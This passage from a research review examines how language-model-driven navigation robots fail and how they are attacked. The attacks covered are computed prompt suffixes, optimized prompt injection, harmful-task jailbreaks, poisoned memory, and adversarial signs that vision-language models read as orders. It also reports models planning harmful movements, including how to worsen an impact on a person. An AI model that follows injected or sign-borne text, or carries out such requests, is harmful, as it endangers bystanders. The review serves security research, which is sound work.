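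NaVid also had trouble with subtler changes. In a laboratory that the team had reconstructed with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that renders realistic views from photographs, NaVid kept turning on the spot and succeeded in 5.8% of runs. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was faint rendering noise, which people running a test would not notice in the images.

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested such faults more systematically, on seven navigators in simulation. Three follow route instructions: NaVid, its successor Uni-NaVid, and ETPNav, a hierarchical system with a depth sensor. The other four search for a named object. The researchers corrupted the camera images in eight ways, including blur, darkness, dirt on the lens and lost frames, and the depth readings in four, including random noise and the gaps that glass and mirrors cause.

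To compare navigators of different ability, they calculated how much of its normal performance each one kept:

PRS = (1/*K*) Σ *m_k* / *m_0*

PRS is the performance retention score, *K* is the number of faults, *m_0* is the success rate without faults, and *m_k* is the success rate with fault *k*. A navigator whose success rate falls from 50% to 25% and one whose rate falls from 10% to 5% both score 0.5, so a high score indicates resilience to faults but not necessarily a high success rate.

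Mild faults such as defocus and flare reduced success by 6 to 7% on average. Darkness combined with sensor noise reduced NaVid's success by about 29%. When frames were missing, success fell by 22% to 27% for the three navigators that rely on the colour image alone, and by 15% for ETPNav.

A depth sensor helps when the image is bad, but it can fail too. VLFM, one of the object searchers, kept 94% of its success under image faults, the best result of the seven, but random noise in its depth readings cut its success from 50% to zero. L3MVN, another object searcher, fell from 50% to 2%. The same noise lowered ETPNav's success by only three points, but missing depth readings brought it down from 56% to 37%. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to how each system uses depth. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only how a system uses depth. Adding a second sensor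 does not automatically make a robot more reliable, because the software also has to cope when the two sensors disagree.

The team then tried three kinds of training to make ETPNav more resistant to these faults. The first, data augmentation, mixes damaged images and depth readings into the training data. In the second, distillation, a student model receives damaged input and learns to match the decisions of a teacher model that has already been trained with augmentation. The third adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to the parts of the network that process images and depth, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

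| Training method for ETPNav | Performance kept under image faults | Performance kept under depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault in every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one fault per route | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Augmentation, more practice on the worst faults | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Augmentation, one stronger fault per route | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

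No method was best on both depth and images. Adapters raised the depth score from 0.62 to 0.89 but did very badly on images, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to an incompatibility with the image-processing network. Distillation looks like the best compromise, but its average combines uneven results. With distillation, ETPNav succeeded in 66% of runs with missing depth data and only 42% with noisy depth data.

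ETPNav was trained on the same types of faults it was tested on, so the scores do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar type. They show even less about how it would handle an attacker, who can search for whatever the training left out.

Jiang and colleagues also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a robotics laboratory. Without faults, both reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed both in noisy darkness and with lost frames, while ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps, respectively. Augmented training reduced ETPNav's step counts to 42 and 46. These results agree with the simulations, but the paper gives only one step count per condition and doesn't report the number of runs. The results are therefore some evidence that augmented training can help on a physical robot, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

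### Stopping in the wrong place and misreading instructions

Some robots reach the right place but fail to stop there. In the Tongji evaluation, CLASH came within 3 metres of the goal in 67 runs but met the strict standard in only 37. In 14 of the other 30, it stopped close enough to count as a success by distance, but in a place that did not match the instruction. In the remaining 16, it did not end the run near the goal.

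The intention and backtracking tasks made this worse because many of them give no clear signal to stop. Both navigators often passed through the target area and continued until they ran out of steps. NaVid had a related problem in VLN-PE. In 70% of its runs, it turned on the spot near the goal for more than 25 steps before stopping. Such a run can still count as a success, but someone waiting for a delivery would probably think the robot had broken down.

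Small changes in wording can cause failures too. In *NavTrust*, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite instructions in different styles without changing the route. Friendly or simple versions reduced NaVid's success by 13 to 18% and ETPNav's by 26 to 33%. Formal or professional versions, which used rarer words, reduced NaVid's success by 22 to 26% and ETPNav's by 37 to 40%. Putting important words in capitals made almost no difference.

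The language of the instructions mattered most. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of runs with instructions in American English, but in only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which had trained on several languages, stayed between 54% and 60% across languages. A developer who tests only in English would miss this failure.

In the same study, the researchers tested an attack that put misleading phrases in front of the instruction. This reduced success by roughly 10 to 30% across the three route-following navigators. For ETPNav, a non-malicious change to a formal tone reduced success more than the attack did. A security test therefore has to compare attacked runs with clean runs that use the same style of instruction. Otherwise, failures caused by the robot's difficulty with the wording may be attributed to the attack.

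In Jiang and colleagues' fourth mitigation, a language model rewrites each instruction into the style the navigator was trained on and removes suspicious text before the run begins. A version of Llama 3.2 that they trained for this purpose raised the retention score by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, which they only prompted, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. On the physical robot, ETPNav failed with a professionally worded instruction but reached the goal in 49 steps after the language model rewrote it. Rewriting shortened Uni-NaVid's route from 55 steps to 33.

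The method works best when the instruction is complete but oddly phrased. It can't supply information that the speaker left out. If someone asks for "the bed" in a flat with two bedrooms, the rewritten instruction is just as ambiguous as the original.

### Network delay

During the Tongji runs, Wang and colleagues noticed that network delay could slow the robot considerably. They did not measure the delay, and their computing times exclude communication, so the results don't show how many failures it caused. CLASH used less total computing time than JanusVLN. Each of its decisions took longer because it could involve a large model on a remote server, but CLASH made fewer decisions per run.

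The effect of a delay depends on how the robot moves. A robot that stops after every action and waits for the next command mostly loses time, unless a person steps in front of it in the meantime. A robot that keeps rolling at half a metre per second covers 50 centimetres, or two JanusVLN forward steps, during the one-second delay that StreamVLN measured outdoors. Standard simulators wait for the model, so the delay doesn't affect the score.

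A model that runs on the robot itself does not need the network. Wang and colleagues recommend working towards this, but onboard computers limit the model's size. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written commands, lists limited onboard hardware among the main obstacles to real-world use.

The largest models are slow at steering robots. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose commercial models on a simulated robot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 66 seconds and 25 model calls per route, or about 2.6 seconds per call. Its predecessor was much slower, at almost four minutes per route, but 2.6 seconds is still a long wait for a robot in a busy corridor.

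### A general-purpose model on a robot dog

Zhou and colleagues tested how well such a model can navigate with very little help. The model can get a picture from one forward camera or issue a short series of basic moves (forward, left, right or stop). It gets no map, depth readings or information about its position. On 100 simulated R2R routes, Claude Fable 5 reached the goal in 68% of runs and the newer Fable 5.1 in 83%. A human tester with the same controls reached it in 94%. The researchers did not train the models for navigation, though they could not verify whether the companies had.

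Fable 5 then steered a Unitree Go2 in 31 episodes, 26 in a laboratory and its corridor and five on an office floor. The model did well when it could decide what to do from what was in front of it. In one episode, the destination depended on whether a calculation was correct. The model worked out that the calculation was wrong and drove to a strip of yellow tape instead of a purple object. It completed all four conditional tasks like this one and all four that asked it to report something. It failed both counting tasks, which required it to remember what it had already seen from another angle, and three of the six multi-stage routes.

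Doorways were also difficult, with three successes in six attempts. The robot's body extends well behind its camera, so the opening can disappear from view while the hind legs are still in it. Sometimes the model turned too early and wedged the robot in the door frame. The interface made such errors hard to correct because it reported the movement the model had ordered, not the movement the robot had made. If the robot turned less than ordered, the model carried on in the wrong direction.

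The simulated runs had the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 18 failures by Opus 5.5, with another copy of the model doing much of the reading, and found that forward moves had silently failed in 10. In one, the robot faced the same doorway from step 87 to step 191 while the interface reported every move as complete. This should be easier to fix than the counting errors, since a robot can measure its own movement and pass the result to the model.

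The physical robot succeeded in 21 of 31 episodes, but Zhou and colleagues decline to treat this as a success rate. They designed the tasks by hand to explore particular abilities, and chose the difficulty and number of repeats as they went along. They ended four runs themselves. The robot had no independent record of its position and no automatic check for success, so they had to reconstruct each episode from stored images and movement reports. With more counting tasks and fewer conditional ones, the same model on the same robot could easily have failed in most of its runs.

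## Attacks through the instruction text

A navigator takes its task from the instruction, so anyone who can change that text may be able to change where the robot goes. Some attacks add a string computed to make wrong moves more likely. Others refine injected text by trial and error, or simply ask the navigator to do something harmful. These attacks often succeed in simulators and on recorded images. There is much less evidence from physical robots, and some attacks require so much access that the attacker could probably steer the robot without them.

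### The suffix attack

Wen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind, the Navigational Prompt Suffix attack, in 2024. Their main target was VELMA, the text-only navigator for street photographs of Manhattan. The attack adds a computed suffix to VELMA's prompt to make its language model predict the wrong action word.

To compute a suffix, the attacker needs a language model with accessible internals and some prompts for which the correct action is known. In outline, the search works like this:

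1. The software adds a set of starting tokens to the end of the prompt.
2. For each of these tokens, it computes a gradient, which estimates how every possible replacement would change the probability of the correct action. It keeps the most promising replacements.
3. It runs the model on a random selection of these replacements and keeps the one that works best.

The gradient only narrows the choice of replacement tokens. The software still has to run the model to test them, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and replacing a token is a large one.

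Wen and colleagues measure the effect of a suffix with a loss function:

L(*x_t*, *a_t*) = −log P(*a_t* | *x_t*)

Here *x_t* is the prompt at step *t* and *a_t* is the correct action. The loss is low when the model gives the correct action a high probability, so an attacker should want it to be high. The printed objective has the opposite sign:

min over *s* of L(*x_t* ⊕ *s*, *a_t*)

where *s* is the suffix and ⊕ means adding it to the prompt. Taken literally, this would find a suffix that helps the navigator. The formulas for choosing replacement tokens have the same sign, so the problem is not confined to one line. The method makes sense if the software maximizes the loss, or if *a_t* stands for a wrong action that the attacker has picked. The code presumably does one of these, because the navigators did get worse.

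An attacker can steer a robot by choosing which wrong action it takes, but only making the correct action less likely gives the attacker no control over which mistake follows. Wen and colleagues measured how often the navigators failed, not whether they went where the attacker had chosen, so their results do not demonstrate steering.

The table shows task completion, the share of Touchdown runs in which the agent stopped at the target or right next to it. Wen and colleagues computed one suffix on LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and another on Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA.

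| Language model in VELMA | Clean | LLaMA suffix | Vicuna suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 3.8% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned (VELMA-FT) | 21.2% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned partly on its own outputs (VELMA-RBL) | 24.5% | 3.9% | 11.2% |

VELMA-RBL navigated best without an attack, but its performance fell the most under attack. Its share of correct decisions at junctions fell from 55.1% to 14.9%. On Map2seq, a second set of Manhattan routes, its task completion fell from 42.5% to 11.4%.

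The results for the general-purpose models are harder to interpret because these navigators rarely reached the target even without the attack. With GPT-4, about six fewer runs in every hundred succeeded when the suffix was added. The share of correct decisions at junctions fell from 38.7% to 17.8%, but the average distance left to the goal grew by less than 2% because the agent had usually been lost already.

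Wen and colleagues' absolute values are safer to cite than their percentage changes, some of which do not match their own table. For GPT-3.5 on Touchdown, they report a 55.88% fall in task completion, but the fall in the table, from 6.2% to 3.0%, is about 52%. They also report a 23.87% increase in the distance left to the goal, but the values in the table differ by about 6%. All six percentages for this navigator on Touchdown fit a different result without an attack, with a task completion of 6.8%, so they may come from an earlier run.

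The table also lacks a comparison with a random string of the same length. The misleading phrases that Jiang and colleagues put in front of instructions lowered success without any gradient search, so some of the damage from the suffix might come from the mere presence of irrelevant text in the prompt. The choice of string does matter, since VELMA-RBL completed 3.9% of its tasks with one suffix and 11.2% with the other. But without the random string, the table can't show how much of the damage is due to the gradient search.

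### Transfer to other models

OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 secret, so Wen and colleagues could not have computed a suffix on either. The suffix they computed on LLaMA still cut task completion by about half for GPT-3.5 and by more for GPT-4. An attacker can therefore prepare the text on an open model and use it against a closed one, although the evidence for this is modest because both GPT models scored low even without the suffix.

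Suffixes may also transfer from a public base model to models fine-tuned from it, which would be more worrying. Wen and colleagues classify the LLaMA suffix as a white-box attack on VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL because both were built from LLaMA. But fine-tuning had changed the weights of both, and they describe computing their suffixes mainly on LLaMA and Vicuna. If they did not recompute the suffix for the fine-tuned versions, the fall from 24.5% to 3.9% came from an attack on the public base model. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its robots would then gain little protection from keeping the fine-tuned model secret.

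All of these models are old by 2026 standards. None of the results cover Claude Fable 5 or the other recent models that Zhou and colleagues used to steer simulated and physical robots.

### Whether a robot moved

Wen and colleagues also added the LLaMA suffix to the instructions of LM-Nav, a navigator built for a physical robot. They report that its success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in a small environment and to 0.3 in a larger one. Their description of robots taking longer routes and not finding the target could easily lead a reader to assume that they had tested a robot.

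In the original tests described in *LM-Nav* (2022), a person first drove a small wheeled robot around to collect images, and software linked these into a graph. GPT-3 then reduced each instruction to a list of landmarks. CLIP matched the landmarks to the stored images, a search algorithm planned a route past them, and a separate navigation model drove the robot. A workstation did all the language processing and planned the route before the robot set off. Anyone with the stored graph can therefore measure, without moving a robot, how a suffix added to the instruction changes the route.

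The paper by Wen and colleagues does not describe any robot hardware, drives to collect images, collisions or human interventions. It illustrates the result with a pair of route maps. Its clean success rates are identical to those in the original paper, where the robot followed 20 instructions over more than 6 kilometres in total. Wen and colleagues most likely took the clean results from the original paper and computed the attacked routes on stored data.

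Wen and colleagues may have compared routes driven without the attack with routes only planned under it, which would make the comparison slightly uneven. In the small environment, the original system planned a correct route for 90% of instructions but completed only 80% on the ground. That gap could not explain a fall in the success rate to 0.1, but the numbers are small. If each environment had ten instructions, as the names EnvSmall-10 and EnvLarge-10 suggest, successes fell from eight to one in one environment and from eight to three in the other.

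The attack also worked differently on LM-Nav. Wen and colleagues designed the suffix to change VELMA's action words, but in LM-Nav, GPT-3 never chooses a movement and the system ignores verbs, so a suffix can do harm only by changing the list of landmarks. The paper does not report which landmarks GPT-3 extracted with the suffix in place, so it is unclear whether the suffix misled the model in some specific way or just added a few landmarks that don't exist.

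### Improving an injected text by trial and error

*PINA*, the January 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, does not require access to the target model's internals. The attacker can insert text into the navigator's "external input channels" and build a simulator that behaves roughly like the target. Liu and colleagues do not specify the channels, but their algorithm combines the injected text with the original instruction, so in practice the attacker writes into the same prompt as the user.

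The software improves the text in a loop. It first runs a navigator in simulation with a candidate text and combines several measures of the run, including path length, distance from the goal and success, into one score:

*S* = Σ *w_i* · *m_i*

where *m_i* are the measures and the weights *w_i* add up to one. This score shows how badly a run went but not which words were responsible. For that, the software uses Llama 2, an open model whose word probabilities it can inspect. It compares the model's predictions with and without the injected text, using the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

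*D* = (1/*L*) Σ_*t* Σ_*v* *P_att*(*v*) · log(*P_att*(*v*) / *P_ori*(*v*))

Here *t* runs over the *L* positions in the text and *v* over all possible tokens at each position. *P_att* and *P_ori* are the probabilities with and without the injection. The software also identifies the positions where the model's confidence changes most. It turns these results into written suggestions, such as keeping an influential word or reordering a phrase, and uses them to rewrite the text. The loop stops when the score passes a threshold or the permitted rounds run out.

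Liu and colleagues tested the finished text on NavGPT, the indoor navigator that works from written descriptions, and on Balcı and colleagues' language-model navigator for drones. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 75% on NavGPT, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 100% on the drone navigator. They count an attack as successful when the run's path-weighted success falls past a statistical threshold, so these rates are not comparable with those of other studies.

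The effect on the routes varied. With GPT-3.5, NavGPT's success weighted by path length fell from 14.3% to 3.56%. Its navigation error, which Liu and colleagues define in this test as the largest distance between the agent's path and the reference path, hardly changed, rising from 8.49 to 8.76. The agent was already far off course before the attack, as VELMA was with GPT-4. NavGPT's error grew more with GPT-4, from 7.07 to 9.51. The drone navigator followed its reference path exactly in the clean runs, but with the injected text its error grew from zero to 81.55.

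The drone result is the most interesting because the navigator worked when it wasn't under attack. But it was also easy to attack. The simplest injection Liu and colleagues tried, which was not optimized, had an attack success rate of 62.5%, and two slightly more elaborate ones reached about 84%. Indoors, optimization made a larger difference, since the best simple injection reached only 50%.

The word-probability analysis seems to contribute less than the simulated runs, since removing it lowered the ASR against NavGPT with GPT-3.5 only from 75% to 69.25%. An attacker would therefore need little more than a simulator and time to run it. However, the simulator in this experiment matched the first target unusually well, because both ran NavGPT with GPT-3.5. The results with GPT-4 and the drone navigator are better evidence of how the attack performs when the attacker's copy differs from the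 real system. Liu and colleagues do not report a trial on a physical robot or drone.

Both Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found that protective wording in the prompt recovered only part of what the attack had cost.

Some newer attacks change the user's own words instead of adding a passage. *SABER* (2026) describes a language-model agent that edits instructions for vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. The agent decides where to replace a word, add a typo or insert a clause, without using gradients from the target model. An operator checking the instruction would probably miss a changed letter more easily than an unfamiliar sentence at the end.

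### Asking a navigator to do harm

An attacker can also give the navigator a harmful task without impairing its abilities. RoboPAIR (2024) automated the search for prompts that make language models order robots to take harmful actions. In *BadNAVer* (May 2025), Lyu and colleagues studied such attacks on vision-and-language navigation. They assume an attacker who can give the robot instructions and observe its behaviour in simulation, but can't see or change the model.

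The three types of attack used 200 harmful requests written for the study, 50 each for physical harm, invasion of privacy, damage to property and misleading behaviour. A direct attack replaces the normal instruction with one of these requests. A jailbreak attack puts a jailbreak passage before the request, often one that assigns the model a role to play. A camouflaged attack adds the request to the end of an ordinary route instruction.

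The tests used 400 indoor routes from R2R and a navigator called MapGPT, which ran on five multimodal models in turn. The simulator's buildings contain few of the people and objects that the requests mention, so Lyu and colleagues used an image generator to add them to the agent's view. If a generated object did not match its description well enough, the software pasted in a cut-out picture instead.

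| Model | Direct | Jailbreak | Camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (8 billion parameters) | 89.0% | 76.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 85.5% | 54.3% | 94.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion) | 94.3% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.8% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 56.5% | 97.0% |

The summary of *BadNAVer* gives an average ASR of over 90%. That figure holds for the direct and camouflaged attacks, but the average over all three attacks is about 85%.

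The jailbreak passages made the attacks less successful. GPT-4o complied with nearly every direct request but with only 56.5% of those preceded by a jailbreak. Lyu and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches the models to detect typical jailbreak language but not harmful movements described in plain words. If they are right, attackers do not need a jailbreak, because the models rarely connect an order to move with the harm it would cause.

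In both model families tested, the larger version was more vulnerable to the camouflaged attack. The attack success rate rose from 79.8% to 94.3% between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 81.5% to 91.0% between two sizes of InternVL3. The larger versions resisted the jailbreak passages better than the smaller ones did. A larger model may be better both at following a long instruction to its end and at recognizing a jailbreak, but two pairs of models are too few to be sure.

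Lyu and colleagues do not state what makes an attempt successful, so it is unclear what these success rates measure. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the harmfulness scores by rating the instruction together with the reasoning the navigator wrote before each move. Two people checked a sample of 150 pieces of this reasoning and broadly agreed with the automatic success rates. Their average harmfulness scores were between 1.8 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is lower than success rates above 90% might suggest.

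The simulated results are good evidence that the models did not refuse, but much weaker evidence about whether a robot would have carried out the request. A written thought doesn't show that a robot would have moved, and the simulator could not have shown the harm in any case. Each painted object exists only in one view from one fixed viewpoint, so an agent that "ran into" it would have jumped to the next photograph, where the object was missing.

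### The physical trial in BadNAVer

Lyu and colleagues also tried the attacks on a physical robot, with five attempts per model for each type of attack. With InternVL3, all 15 attempts succeeded by their count. With Gemini 2.0, 11 of 15 succeeded: all five direct attacks, four of the five jailbreaks and two of the five camouflaged attacks. They mistakenly describe Gemini as an open-source model and InternVL3 as a closed one in the accompanying text.

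Of these three attacks, only *BadNAVer* has a reported trial on a robot. In that trial, the models also accepted harmful requests when the pictures came from a real camera in a real room, so their behaviour in the simulator was not just a reaction to odd-looking rendered objects.

Lyu and colleagues do not establish that the robot did what the attacker asked. They give few details of the robot or its movements, and they do not report its speed, how close it came to anyone or whether it touched anything. The one case they discuss in detail is a jailbreak attempt with Gemini involving a request to knock a person over. Their evidence is again the model's written reasoning, which covered how to make the impact worse. Whether the robot could have knocked anyone over would depend on its weight, speed and obstacle avoidance.

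The trial also has no runs with ordinary instructions. If the robot often failed to reach an ordinary destination, it would probably have failed to reach a victim too. The camouflaged attack worked on Gemini in 92.5% of simulated runs but only two of five physical ones. The difference might be real, since the harmful part comes after a normal route that the robot must complete first, but with five physical runs it could also be chance.

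### Which attackers could write to the prompt

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, analysed how outside data could reach the motors of a ground robot that uses a language model in the cloud. They did not test a robot. In the shortest attack they describe, an operator types a crafted instruction into the robot's interface, which checks only the instruction's form. A server then sends the model the instruction along with a description of the scene, the task history and the safety rules. If the model returns an unsafe plan, the server passes it to the robot.

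An attack through the instruction text succeeds only if the attacker can insert text into the instructions, the model turns that text into an unsafe plan, and nothing later stops the plan. The experiments on navigators mostly test the second condition. The researchers entered the text themselves, so their success rates apply to an attacker who already has access.

The suffix attack may need the most access. In one passage, Wen and colleagues add the suffix to the user's instruction, and in another they add it to the complete prompt. The navigator's own software assembles the complete prompt and adds a new observation at each step. Anyone who can edit the prompt inside that software can probably edit the model's answer too, and changing "forward" to "left" is much easier than computing a suffix. The same objection applies to an attack by Jiang and colleagues, who inserted misleading phrases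 into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, describes an attack that intercepts the network traffic between a robot and its model. The attacker can change the data on its way to the model, which amounts to prompt injection, or change the command on its way back, which doesn't require manipulating the model. In one example, the attacker replaces the model's command with an order to continue cleaning, so the robot acts against the model's decision.

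Some attackers can take control of a robot without going through the language model, so they don't need a carefully optimized instruction. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports a Bluetooth flaw that gives an attacker within radio range complete control of several Unitree robots, including the Go2, the robot dog that He and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used in their navigation trials. An infected robot could also take over others nearby. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described two more flaws that give an attacker complete control of a humanoid robot. The Hacker News could not confirm which software version fixes them.

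Text attacks make more sense when the attacker has only partial access. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that an outsider with a stolen password can submit instructions like any operator. Many such accounts presumably let people set tasks but not drive the motors or change the software, so the attacker could influence the robot only through text. A misleading instruction may also be harder to trace than altered software, because the incident could look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

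An attacker may not need an account if the robot's software puts other people's text into the prompt. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, lists transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other agents as possible sources. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a case in which the model retrieves a planted entry about the safety rules from an outside database during planning. The operator's server cannot check the entry because the server never receives it. If the robot saves such text to its memory, the attack can return in later tasks. In experiments with several robot agents, *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found that an injection could also spread from one agent to others through shared parts of their prompts.

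This is a plausible way to attack a delivery robot that reads customers' notes, for example, and it fits the "external input channels" in *PINA*. However, the standard navigation benchmarks have no such channels, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether their text still worked after passing through a booking system, a database or a speech recognizer.

The people with the easiest access to a robot's instructions are those it is supposed to obey and those close enough to talk to it. A hotel guest can give a robot a harmful order without breaking into anything. If the attack is spoken aloud, transcription might change the exact wording of a computed adversarial suffix, but a plain request should still work.

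In the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a 2025 Chaos Computer Club conference talk, security researchers report that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to jailbreak the language-model agent on a Unitree humanoid and go on to gain full control of the robot. The agent was not a navigator, and a short abstract is limited evidence, but it shows that an attacker doesn't necessarily need control of the machine to write to the prompt.

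For a robot in a public building, the most plausible attacker through text is therefore a user or passer-by with no technical access. The direct requests in *BadNAVer* come closest to this situation, and the models rarely refused them. No one has measured how often a robot would then carry out the request.

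## Attacks through the surroundings

A camera is also a text input if the model behind it can read. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as

*y* = *f_l*(*f_v*(*I*), *f_t*(*p*))

The vision encoder *f_v* turns the camera image *I* into numerical vectors, and the tokenizer *f_t* does the same for the written prompt *p*. The language model *f_l* produces the output *y* from both. When the image contains a sign, the model receives the sign's text along with the owner's instruction and may mistake that text for an order. Developers can't simply remove the ability to read, because a robot may need it to find a room by its number.

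An attacker who uses a sign doesn't need access to the robot's software. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can put up a sign in the robot's view and take it down afterwards, but can't touch the robot or alter its camera feed. They also assume that the attacker can query the same model in advance and knows the robot's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. They argue that product documentation or leaks often reveal this information. An ordinary passer-by probably wouldn't have it, but could still try a sign without it.

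### How CHAI chooses a sign

Writing an order on a sign is often not enough to change a model's decision. In one driving example, GPT-4o correctly decided to wait for pedestrians despite a sign with a one-word order to drive on. When Burbano and colleagues changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the model decided to drive.

CHAI therefore searches for wording and appearance together. One language model proposes short phrases and gets feedback on which of them changed the target model's answer. A second search tries combinations of phrase and colour, and concentrates on the ones that work best. It needs the target's answers but not its weights. In formal terms, the search looks for

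max over π of Σ_*i* 𝟙[*f*(*p*, *g*(*I_i*; π)) = *y_i^t*]

where π is the combination of phrase and colours, *g* pastes the sign into image *I_i*, and *y_i^t* is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. A sign that works on three images out of four scores 3. The sum covers several images because the attacker knows the place but not the exact picture the camera will take. SceneTAP, an earlier method, designs a separate sign for each image.

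Wording usually matters more than colour. In a test where GPT-4o picks a landing site for a drone, a badly chosen phrase in optimized colours succeeded in 6.3% of cases. Phrases from CHAI's own search succeeded in 25.5% of cases in plain colours, and the full method, which also optimizes the colours, succeeded in 72.75%. In a vehicle-tracking test, the search's phrases succeeded in 86.5% of cases in plain colours, and optimizing the colours added only about five percentage points. Some of the apparent gain from colour may come from the choice of phrase, because the plain-colour results cover all the phrases the search collected, while the full method uses the best one.

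### Landing, driving and tracking

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on three tasks with two models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the landing task, the model must choose to land on either an empty roof or a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM prompts the model with a series of questions about street photographs and then prompts it for an action. In the tracking task, a drone system called CloudTrack looks for a particular police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car to match it.

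The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The signs had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on InternVL. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving cases without any sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If that is right, a model that recognizes text better may be easier to mislead with a sign, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

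GPT-4o detected the danger in these tests but still acted unsafely. In one driving example, it identified the pedestrians on the crossing but chose to turn left across their path, on the grounds that this followed the traffic signals. In another, it followed the attacker's sign instead of a genuine stop sign at the roadside.

These figures come from tests on just over one hundred images, not on moving vehicles. The driving images are photographs from a public dataset, and the landing and tracking images come from simulators. The software added the signs digitally, and an attack counted as successful if the model gave the wrong answer.

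Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a closed loop in the drone simulator AirSim. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign on the other roof, which was strewn with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. The simulated camera shook and the light changed during the approach, so the sign worked under more varied conditions than in a single still image. But the drone flew the same approach each time, and the task involved only one choice between two roofs, while a navigator in a building makes dozens of choices. Burbano and colleagues also don't state how many runs the 92% is based on.

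### The robot vehicle and its photographs

The most realistic part of *CHAI* uses a small research car with a forward camera. Burbano and colleagues parked a second car in front of it as an obstacle, so the correct decision was to stop. They photographed the scene under different lighting, used the photographs to design a sign for each model, and printed the signs. They then took new photographs with the sign on the obstacle car or beside it.

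| Sign | GPT-4o answers "proceed" | InternVL answers "proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the car ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the car ahead | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The test shows that a printed sign still works when a real camera captures it with imperfect light and lens distortion. The effect on GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance. For InternVL, the difference between the two positions could easily be due to chance, since the reported uncertainty is almost 18 points either way.

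In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues write that their experiments show a sign hijacking a model "in a closed-loop setting". This claim is too strong for the physical trial. They define success as a command that makes the car drive forward and collide, but they describe measuring the model's answer to each photograph. They report no collisions, speeds or stopping distances for the car. On the five-level scale of realism, the trial belongs with tests on real camera frames. The paper's closed-loop test is the simulated drone landing.

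The difference matters because a robot makes many decisions in a row. Even without an attacker's sign, GPT-4o wrongly answered "proceed" in 4.3% of the photographs. If a stationary car sent the model a new picture every second and each answer were independent, the car would have an even chance of moving towards the obstacle within about 16 seconds. Similar pictures tend to produce similar answers, so real answers are not independent, but a low error rate per photograph still does not guarantee a safe drive. A sign's effect could also weaken as the car moves, because the sign may leave the camera's view or the obstacle may fill it, and the model might then stop the car in time.

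The trial also lacks a control with a harmless sign. For the clean photographs, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs, so the attacked scenes contained an extra object as well as the words. A blank sheet or an unrelated notice in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the words. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the words mattered. In one, it read the sign, noted that driving forward could cause a collision, and then recommended driving forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

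### Harmful orders on a wall

A sign can also carry a harmful request, like the typed requests in *BadNAVer*. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, call this attack an indirect environmental jailbreak. They pasted text onto pictures from AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and asked six models to plan a robot's actions. The 3,957 harmful tasks included injuring people or animals, breaking objects and invading someone's privacy. They used GPT-4o to classify each plan as harmful or not.

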